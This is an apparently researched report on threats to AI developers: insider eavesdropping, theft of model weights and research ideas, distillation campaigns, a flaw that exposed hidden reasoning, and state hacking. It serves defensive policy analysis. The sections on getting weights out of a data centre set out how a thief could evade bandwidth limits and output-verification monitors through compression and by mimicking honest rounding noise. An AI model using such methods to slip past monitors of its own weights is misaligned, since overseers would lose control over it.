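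Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive discussions of OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

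Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the evidence in the criminal complaint. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and was not authorised to enter the room. Cameras had recorded the engineer near it on several dates. On 5 October, after the discovery, the engineer allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag elsewhere in the building and found the engineer's wallet and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors also cite the engineer's earlier searches about OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars, and questions to a chatbot about building a recording device.

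These are allegations, and the engineer is presumed innocent. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgement. The Justice Department identified the engineer as a Saudi national, but the charge is eavesdropping, which prosecutors can prove without showing any link to a foreign government. After Ding's case, it would be rash to assume that such a link exists.

TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. But someone who hides a recording device in a meeting room is presumably after what people say there.

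### Why research ideas are harder to guard than weights

In four of the six cases, the intruder reached or tried to reach places where people discuss or write down how their technology works: a staff forum, engineering documents, chat messages and meeting transcripts, and an executive meeting room. This is roughly what one would expect from RAND's 2026 study of research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such ideas algorithmic insights, and point out that what makes them valuable, such as being compact and easy to apply elsewhere, also makes them easy to steal.

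A comparison of sizes makes the point. Two thousand pages of plain text, at about 3,000 characters a page, come to roughly six megabytes. A single terabyte, which is less than a frontier model's weights take up, is more than 150,000 times as much. A defender can hope to notice terabytes leaving the building, or physically limit how fast data can flow. Neither measure is much use against a file the size of a few photographs, and none at all against an employee's memory. (Much of what Ding took concerned chips, which RAND's study would count as computing power instead of ideas, but documents about either leave a company in the same way.)

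Much weaker attackers can also obtain ideas. In RAND's 2024 study, no method of stealing weights looked very promising for amateurs, but participants rated several ways of obtaining ideas without hacking as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Employees give ideas away in casual conversations and conference talks, without being bribed or threatened.

RAND's main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, dividing people, documents and computer systems so that each employee knows only what the job requires. An idea is then recorded in fewer places, and fewer people can explain it in full. The first two of RAND's five security levels for ideas are basic good practice. At the third, a company classifies its documents by sensitivity, separates its networks, checks its suppliers and starts an insider-threat programme. RAND thinks a frontier developer could probably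 begin on all of this now without changing beyond recognition as a company.

The fourth and fifth levels would change how researchers work, through shielded rooms that let no signals escape, government-style vetting, and limits on whom researchers may talk to and where they may travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to hurt productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights, because a company can protect a file without changing most people's working day. Researchers make progress partly by telling one another what they have tried, so a developer that split them into sealed groups might keep its secrets but make fewer discoveries.

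For this reason a developer might sensibly protect its weights at the fourth level and its ideas only at the second. RAND doesn't recommend a combination, and leaves the developer to judge which ideas are worth the effort of protecting. But someone who steals the weights can learn some of the ideas from them, so protecting the ideas requires protecting the weights and then taking further measures.

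This weakens one of the proposals for putting security first. A rule that holds back a model until its weights are safe does not protect the ideas behind it, which researchers discuss for months before training ends. A government worried mainly about rivals catching up would need rules for the research itself. Protecting the weights would help much more if the main worry were someone misusing one dangerous model, because a thief with only the ideas still needs the computers, data and time to train a model.

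### What the absence of a known theft is worth

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The Washington Times (2024) reported on an inquiry by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, whose founders spoke to insiders at leading developers. One insider described a security official who was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. Gladstone's founders were baffled that anyone would expect spies to reveal what they had stolen.

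A government that stole a model for its intelligence services would have no reason to enter it in public rankings, and a company that stole research ideas could build them into a model that looked nothing like the original. Even a close resemblance between two models wouldn't prove theft, since distillation can also produce one.

If thieves and victims nearly always keep quiet, the lack of public reports that a state has stolen a leading model's weights is weak evidence that none has. Suppose we start with an arbitrary 30 per cent estimate of the chance that such a theft has already happened. If half of such thefts would have become public by now, hearing of none lowers the estimate to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18 per cent. If one in ten would have become public, it falls only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.70), or about 28 per cent.

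There are good reasons to think that break-ins and thefts at AI developers usually go undisclosed. Many of RAND's national-security experts said this about attacks by states in general. OpenAI kept a comparatively minor intrusion to itself for more than a year. Victims also can't disclose what they haven't noticed, and Google took 19 months to notice the theft in a case the judge called feeble.

The same reasoning does not support the claim that theft is already common. Edouard Harris, one of Gladstone's founders, told the newspaper that American AI technology was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gives no example of stolen weights. We would expect silence whether states had stolen a great deal or nothing, so an estimate has to rest mostly on other things, such as what states want, what they can do and how good the defences are.

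The lack of a known theft will probably become stronger evidence over time that none has happened. Secrets of this size tend to come out eventually through defectors, court cases or later investigations, and the most valuable models are still new, so there has been little time for that. Ten years without a known theft would be considerably more reassuring than the present record.

### From small teams to states

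Hacktron and Cathedral quite strongly suggest that states could break into these companies too, because a leading intelligence service could very likely enter any system that three researchers can enter in three days or a start-up's agents can enter in half a day. Unless the companies have greatly improved their security since then, they should assume that a state can get into their ordinary business systems.

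Those systems are useful to a spy even if they contain no weights. Salaries and job offers can help identify employees who feel underpaid or are about to leave. Internal messages may reveal who manages the model storage and which defences staff complain about. The spy could use this information to recruit an insider or to write a convincing email to the right person.

A state that can break into an AI developer may still be unable to reach the weights. Its chance of stealing them is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of then getting past whatever protects the weights from the rest of the company. The recent break-ins suggest that, for a state, the chance of getting in is close to 1. Cathedral's agents stopped far short of the weights, which tells us little about the chance of getting from entry to the weights. That chance could be 5 per cent or 60 per cent, and most of the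 argument about whether developers are secure enough is about how high it is.

The two firms may also not be typical. We rarely hear about researchers who tried to break in and gave up, so AI developers may be harder to enter than these two successes suggest. The two cases may also understate the damage an attacker could do, because security researchers normally stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, whereas a spy would carry on and might get further.

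A state attacker would differ most in how hard it is to detect. Anthropic noticed some of what Cathedral's agents did and shut them out the same day, which is a success for its monitoring. But the agents finished in under 12 hours, so they weren't trying very hard to avoid notice. The hackers behind the SolarWinds operation, who also got in through a supplier's software, stayed hidden for about 14 months. A developer that can catch a fast intruder might still miss a slow one, and no incident made public so far involved a known state operation of that kind against an AI developer.

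## Getting a model's weights out of a data centre

A server running a frontier model sends each customer very little data, so a sudden transfer of the model's weights, which take up terabytes, would look unusual. A thief who has reached the weights can make the transfer less noticeable by sending them slowly, but then risks discovery for longer.

### How long a theft takes

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Davis Brown and colleagues, expresses this trade-off as a simple formula. It assumes that the thief has already broken into a server that runs the model and can read the weights there, but can't physically enter the data centre. The number of days needed is

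T = (M × c) / D

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, and D is the amount of data that can leave unnoticed each day. If the developer has a chance p of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. A theft that the developer interrupts counts as a failure, because part of a model is worth much less than the whole.

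Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, a thief can send out ten gigabytes a day without standing out, and the daily chance of detection, p, is 1 per cent. The theft takes 200 days and has about a 13 per cent chance of success. If the thief first compresses the weights by a factor of 16, it takes 12.5 days and the chance of success rises to about 88 per cent.

The formula assumes that p, the daily chance of detection, stays the same however fast the thief works, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the example, doubling the speed to 20 gigabytes a day would raise the chances of a thief who doesn't compress the weights from 13 to 37 per cent. If moving data faster also doubled the daily chance of detection, the thief would gain nothing from the extra speed. Compression would still help, because the thief would have less data to move.

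The paper also gives estimates for a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights that fill 3.6 terabytes. The times in the table below are close to the worst case for the developer, because they use the paper's upper estimates of how much data a thief could get out unnoticed. The last column assumes 32-fold compression, which the paper describes as extreme.

| What users receive | Unnoticed outflow per day | Time for full weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
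|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 23 TB | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

If the weights can leave only through text output, and the daily chance of detection is 0.1 per cent, as the paper assumes, compressing the weights raises a thief's chance of success from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. The kind of output matters even more, because video can carry tens of thousands of times as much stolen data as text. The paper therefore suggests keeping the language model's servers physically separate from those that send finished images and sound to users, so that little besides text has to leave the machines that hold the weights.

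### How far the weights will shrink

Developers already compress their models to run them more cheaply, often by a factor of two or four. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief could compress the model further, even if that badly damaged it, and repair it later with more training at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model with 1.5 billion weights of 16 bits each. They compressed it to an average of 1.15 bits per weight and then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of what its makers had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25 per cent, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. A model with random starting weights scored 25.6 after the same training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

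The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The test score also understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model assigned the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original did.

The method did less well on a larger model. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2 scored 70.5 before compression and 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, losing nearly half of its advantage over guessing. At three bits per weight it scored 65.5, but an existing compression method did just as well. The authors had repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one, and more training might have recovered more of the lost score.

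The paper's claims of 100-fold compression and beyond have much weaker support. They rest largely on Llama-3-70B, whose weights the researchers shrank 160-fold while keeping the average numerical error low. A low average error doesn't guarantee a working model, and they didn't run full tests of whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Larger models tended to show smaller errors, which is a reason to worry about frontier models.

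A thief could succeed with far less than 100-fold compression, though. In the two-terabyte example, shrinking the weights by a factor of five would cut the time needed to steal them to 40 days and raise the chance of success to 67 per cent. Developers should probably assume that a determined thief could compress the weights at least that much, and plan their defences around the compressed size.

### Limiting how much data can leave

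The most direct defence is an outbound bandwidth limit, the cap on outgoing data that RAND includes at SL4. If the only cable out of a data centre can carry 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controls every computer inside still can't send more than that over it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for a cap built into hardware because such a cap would hold even if nobody noticed the theft.

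A limit on how much data can leave the data centre must still let out answers to customers, which travel through the same cable that a thief would use to steal the weights. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that this might not be a serious obstacle. He imagined a future model that filled 100 terabytes and wrote a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. If the developer could compress each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would take up only 10 terabytes. The developer could then set the limit too low for the weights to get out during the model's working life.

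A tenth of a bit per token was optimistic. Redwood's experiments with small models got below one bit, but Greenblatt doubted that the method would reach a tenth without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much room as the weights. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave limits about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

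More recent estimates of traffic are less encouraging. Rinberg (2026) guesses in *Text compression can help secure model weights* that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about a terabyte. A limit that left room for all that text would delay a thief by about a day. One reader's estimate put both figures between one and ten terabytes for each data centre, so the delay could be several times longer or shorter. A thief would struggle to use the whole capacity, because every customer would stop receiving answers and somebody would notice. The limit mainly gives the developer some time to detect the theft and respond.

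Compressing the customers' text would allow a tighter limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) ran the same weaker model on both sides of the barrier to predict the text, so the protected side had to send only what that model failed to predict. This shrank typical chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size, which would make a one-day theft of the weights take ten days. Asking the stronger model to rewrite its answers more concisely shrank maths and coding answers to between 3 and 4 per cent of their size, which would make the theft take roughly a month.

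They also tried a far more extreme method, in which a small model outside the barrier drafts an answer and asks a stronger model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten replies have to leave, which could lengthen a one-day theft of the weights to between eight months and more than four years. On eight tests, the small model corrected between 7 and 72 per cent of the answers that it had got wrong but the stronger model had got right. However, it did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, and the stronger model was given the correct solutions before it replied, so developers can't yet rely on this method to serve customers.

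Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced in May 2025 that the company had begun to use "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before the company noticed, which implies that they weren't yet. It also said that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data left its systems, which had improved its ability to detect intrusions. This is some evidence against the RAND experts who dismissed such limits as ineffective, although it comes from Anthropic itself, which gave no figures.

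A bandwidth limit works best for a model with few users, because little legitimate output has to leave the data centre. A developer that keeps a model for internal use can put researchers' computers behind the same barrier and let only their results out. Holding a model back from general release therefore makes its weights easier to protect, and also reduces misuse by customers. The developer loses much of this protection once it sells the model to millions of people.

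### Checking the model's answers

A thief can still use whatever capacity the limit allows, so a developer might also check that the outgoing text is what the model should have written. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues designed a system to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using a random-number generator. The generator's starting value, called the seed, determines the numbers it produces, so the same model given the same prompt and seed should write the same answer. In the proposed system, the developer records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample. Any significant difference from the recorded answers suggests a bug or an intruder.

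Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing one, because the trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The server can also check only a sample of the answers. If an intruder has altered 1 per cent of them, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one altered answer.

However, honest servers don't reproduce their answers exactly. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and when two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. The paper reports that about 2 per cent of tokens were uncertain in this way. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to stay within these honest variations, and the paper calculates the most information such variations could carry.

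For a model with 30 billion weights, a thief could smuggle out less than 0.5 per cent of the data that the text could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. The result also holds only if the intruder cannot alter the records, tamper with the trusted server or predict which answers it will check. Someone who had taken over much of the company's network might be able to do one of these things.

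False alarms are another problem. The paper's abstract gives the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged by the system as below one in 100, but the main text gives it as one in 10,000. If errors were independent, about 5 per cent of 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at the lower rate, and nearly all would at the higher rate.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 rule on four models. The earlier paper did not specify how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the team raised an alarm at the first token that the rule classed as dangerous. Used this way, the rule raised an alarm on nearly every run of 250 honest answers and failed to detect a thief who didn't know the seed.

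Their own test keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises after an answer with suspicious differences and falls after an ordinary one. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the customers' prompts and the developer's systems stay much as they were when the test was set up. The test caught the thief who didn't know the seed every time, after a median of between 6 and 14 answers depending on the model.

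A thief who knows the seed can imitate honest rounding errors much better. On one model with 30 billion weights, the new test never caught such a thief within 250 answers, even when the thief leaked data at the highest rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token. At a terabyte of text a day and four characters per token, a thief who controlled all the output could leak nearly one gigabyte a day at that rate. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take almost three years, or about 75 days if 14-fold compression worked on a frontier model. Longer monitoring might well catch the thief before then, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

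Small secrets are much harder to protect. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief could smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, or roughly a dozen pages. If the thief had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from somewhere less secure, they would need only the key to decrypt it.

### Identifying a stolen copy

If a developer fails to prevent a theft, it may still be able to trace it using a forensic watermark, a label hidden in the model's weights. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model, which together encoded 128 bits recording when and where that copy was in use. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, so a developer could quickly give each server its own. They could still read the label without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

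They considered this the most promising of the three defences they tried. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, worked better at first. But they showed that a thief could undo the rearrangement for a single layer with little computation, though recovering a whole model appeared much harder.

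A watermark doesn't stop anyone from stealing or using the weights, and the developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen file. A criminal who sold copies might make that possible, but an intelligence service that ran the model in secret probably wouldn't. The paper's tests also didn't include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Even an ordinary repair after heavy compression could damage it, since the paper's repair of the small Qwen2 model used about 800 times as much training as the watermark test.

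### Thefts that avoid the network

Neither bandwidth limits nor checks on answers stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes. Redwood Research suggested a data centre with one entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. A spy might still get through, but would take a much greater personal risk than a hacker abroad.

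An attacker with physical access could also read the weights while the machines are using them, for instance by attaching a device to the connection between a server and its AI chips. According to *CloakLM*, current confidential computing controls which software may read a chip's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted. The paper proposes scattering the weights across memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. This is meant only to make theft harder, and it fails against an intruder who controls the server's operating system.

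Other attackers may not need to move the weights. The contractors who used Mythos Preview ran it on Anthropic's own machines, and an attacker can distil a model using only its ordinary answers. Bandwidth limits also protect only the copies behind them, so they help little if a developer leaves another copy on a research server or in a poorly guarded backup. It is therefore sensible to start by following RAND's advice to gather the weights into a few controlled systems.

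## Copying a model through its public service

A company can distil a rival's model without access to its weights, by sending it questions as a customer would and training its own model on the answers. Researchers call the rival's model the teacher and the company's model the student.

### How distillation works

The copier needs a model of its own to start from, a large set of prompts and access to the teacher. It sends the prompts, saves the replies and throws out the bad ones. Then it trains the student to write the same replies. For a prompt x and a reply made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

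−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same reply itself.

A copying project can be quite small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve a model made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A copier can also use the copied model to write practice tasks or grade the attempts of the model being trained.

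The reasoning a teacher writes before it answers is especially useful for training a student. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and shows which approaches failed and how the teacher corrected them. Developers therefore often hide the reasoning or show customers only a summary. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests on coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on the exact reasoning did better than students trained on summaries.

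The student usually remains weaker than its teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. In experiments reported in *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), smaller students stayed further below their teacher. On a hard mathematics contest, students with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights scored at most a tenth of what the teacher did when each model had one attempt per problem. The gains came from problems the students could already solve some of the time, so distillation mostly made them more reliable. These students were tiny, and a large Chinese developer's model would presumably get much closer to its teacher.

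The student model doesn't inherit the teacher model's safeguards, since whoever makes the copy has no reason to keep refusals in the training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking work even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible because better general reasoning helps with most tasks, but Anthropic gave no figures, and it is hard to say how dangerous such a copy would be.

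### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which resell access through accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards.

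By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and published counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

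These add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure. Copying may not have grown twelvefold, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic. Not every exchange became training data. Alibaba, for instance, also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. At its peak it collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each with an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic says the results went into three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

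Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible, but outsiders can't inspect the account records behind that judgement. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory listed the models each company had targeted.

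Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. This overlap is some corroboration, but it is weaker if the agencies relied on data from Anthropic and its competitors.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July and tried to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The operators manipulated the models into giving the reasoning back, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

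### The flaw that exposed OpenAI's reasoning

The security firm Xint showed in October that customers could still recover reasoning that OpenAI normally withholds, by exploiting a flaw in a feature that compresses long conversations. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that Xint found the flaw in August and that OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward.

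OpenAI had already added protections in August, after a research paper described a related attack that worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those protections didn't cover the compression feature.

Townsend (2026) suggests in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw might have made copying cheaper, because a copier learns more from each exchange that includes the full reasoning. Xint didn't report training a model on what it extracted, so how much money this would save is unknown.

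### How much distillation explains

Distillation is not in itself illegal. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method, and frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic do restrict training competing models on their models' outputs, but only by contract. Using stolen cards and false identities is more clearly wrong than the training itself.

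When US officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's embassy had earlier called an April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

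Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes borrowing in the other direction, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. The two cases are only partly comparable, because a company that publishes its weights expects others to build on them, whereas Anthropic had tried to keep these users out.

Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All the parties have an interest in the answer, including Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports limits on selling them chips. Anthropic has argued that distillation explains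 progress that would otherwise suggest the limits don't work.

The exchange counts measure how hard the Chinese developers tried, not how much they gained. The developers could measure the gain by training the same model with and without the copied data, but they are unlikely to publish the result. A more modest claim, made in Just Security, is that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. This claim is easier to defend, and the two people who spoke to Reuters could accept it.

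Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, although they sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the copies' abilities may not last as American companies get better at stopping distillation, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. If he is right, Chinese models should fall behind as the defences improve. But the United States announced tighter chip restrictions in November, so it will be difficult to tell which policy caused any change.

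### Defences that keep the model on sale

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive, and Anthropic now requires them when it sees signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve. The checks do less against stolen API keys, which belong to genuine customers, and they can't stop a genuine customer's conversations from being sold. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from vendors whose services had logged other people's exchanges with Claude.

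Limits on how much each account may use the model would do little to prevent copying, because attackers can spread their requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts, averaging about 850 exchanges each per day. Under a cap of 100 a day, it would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up that volume, and Anthropic had already seen a single proxy network run more than 20,000 at once. The cap would also inconvenience programmers, whose AI agents can easily make hundreds of requests a day. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six per account per day, too few for any sensible limit to catch.

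Detecting linked accounts is better suited to the problem, because a large campaign leaves patterns that no single account shows. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

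A developer that stops a campaign after a week may have stopped it too late, because Anthropic's research found that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. At the peak rate, Alibaba could collect in about two and a half minutes as many exchanges as the Shanghai project used. The developer can still deny the copier the next model's answers. In February, Anthropic described MiniMax redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

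The agencies' advisory recommended better detection and more intelligence sharing between companies, according to MeriTalk. It also recommended that developers who suspect distillation subtly alter the answers to make them less useful as training data. Honest customers whom the system flags by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it.

This kind of defence may also work less well than early tests suggested. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested such defences on mathematics problems in *The Distillation Game*. Earlier studies had assumed that the copier would give every answer equal weight in training. When the copier's model instead gave more weight to the answers that taught it most, its accuracy against the leading defences was roughly 50 per cent higher. One of those defences also made the original model take 2.9 times as long to produce its answers, while the researchers'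 alternative made it take 1.6 times as long.

Hiding a model's reasoning is the defence with the best test results. O’Shei reports that OpenAI cut the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation from 54.0 per cent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra in an internal test. But an average can understate the risk from an attacker who tries many techniques and reuses the ones that work. Anthropic watched one developer try more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then build a larger campaign on the few that worked. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, 12,000 attempts would still produce about 24 successes, and the copier needs only one that it can repeat.

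Allouah and colleagues trained student models on the summaries of reasoning that commercial frontier models provide, and found that the students still gained some ability. O'Shei objects to hiding the full reasoning from customers because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, and people who can't read it may notice too late to stop a destructive action.

Together these measures can make copying slower and more expensive. They may well deter smaller companies, but they are unlikely to stop a large developer that has money, patience and little fear of punishment. Lawfare doubted that the US government's plan in April would frighten Chinese developers, and the campaigns Anthropic counted from May to July suggest it didn't.

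### What this means for holding models back

Protecting the weights perfectly would not have prevented any of this. Unlike a thief, a copier has to wait until it can get the model's answers. A security condition meant to prevent copying should therefore apply to a model's release, not its training. A developer can finish a model and use it internally with little risk of distillation, provided it controls who has access. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public.

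A condition on release is harder to justify for copying than for theft. The copy is usually weaker and arrives later, so the harm is smaller. The losses from waiting may also be much larger, because no known set of protections prevents the copying of a model that anyone can use, and a developer that waited for one might never sell the model.

A developer could instead withhold only the abilities that would be most dangerous in a copy. Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, has strong safeguards against use for hacking. When Zhipu tried to copy its hacking skills, the safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then turned to another American developer's leading model, and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Withholding a dangerous ability therefore works only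 as long as nobody, including the developer itself, sells a model that has the ability with weaker safeguards.

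## State hacking of critical infrastructure and what AI adds to it

Governments were breaking into power and water companies before AI models could give them much help. The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. In February 2024 the agencies reported that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the group had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

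### How Volt Typhoon works

The group first studies a target's network and the people who run it. It usually breaks in through an internet-facing device, such as a firewall or router, often using published attack code for a known flaw and sometimes using a zero-day. Then it looks for an administrator's password, with which it can copy the database where a Windows network stores everyone's passwords in scrambled form and crack them offline.

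From then on the hackers can log in as if they were staff. They rarely install malicious software, preferring the tools that come with Windows, and they delete selected logs. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours, when a login would look odd.

The hackers' real target is probably not utilities' office computers but their operational technology, the computers that control pumps, switches and other physical equipment. CISA describes the hackers trying manufacturers' default passwords on these systems. In one confirmed case, they had entered one control system and could have reached a second.

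The agencies concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war with the United States. They inferred this from the group's choice of targets and from how little it did once inside. It kept renewing its stolen passwords, and in one case probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. But security companies did not see it taking the sort of data a spy would want. The inference is reasonable, though the advisory describes preparation, not an actual loss of power or water. China may also benefit from access it never uses. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that its hacking gives it leverage in peacetime as well as a weapon in a conflict.

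The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon has kept operating despite being exposed. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes new research into a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The hackers hid behind a rapidly changing set of hijacked devices, called Silent Train, and used it to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Earlier, in August, US authorities disrupted a years-long Chinese-backed campaign against the Energy Department and power companies, according to court records cited in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026).

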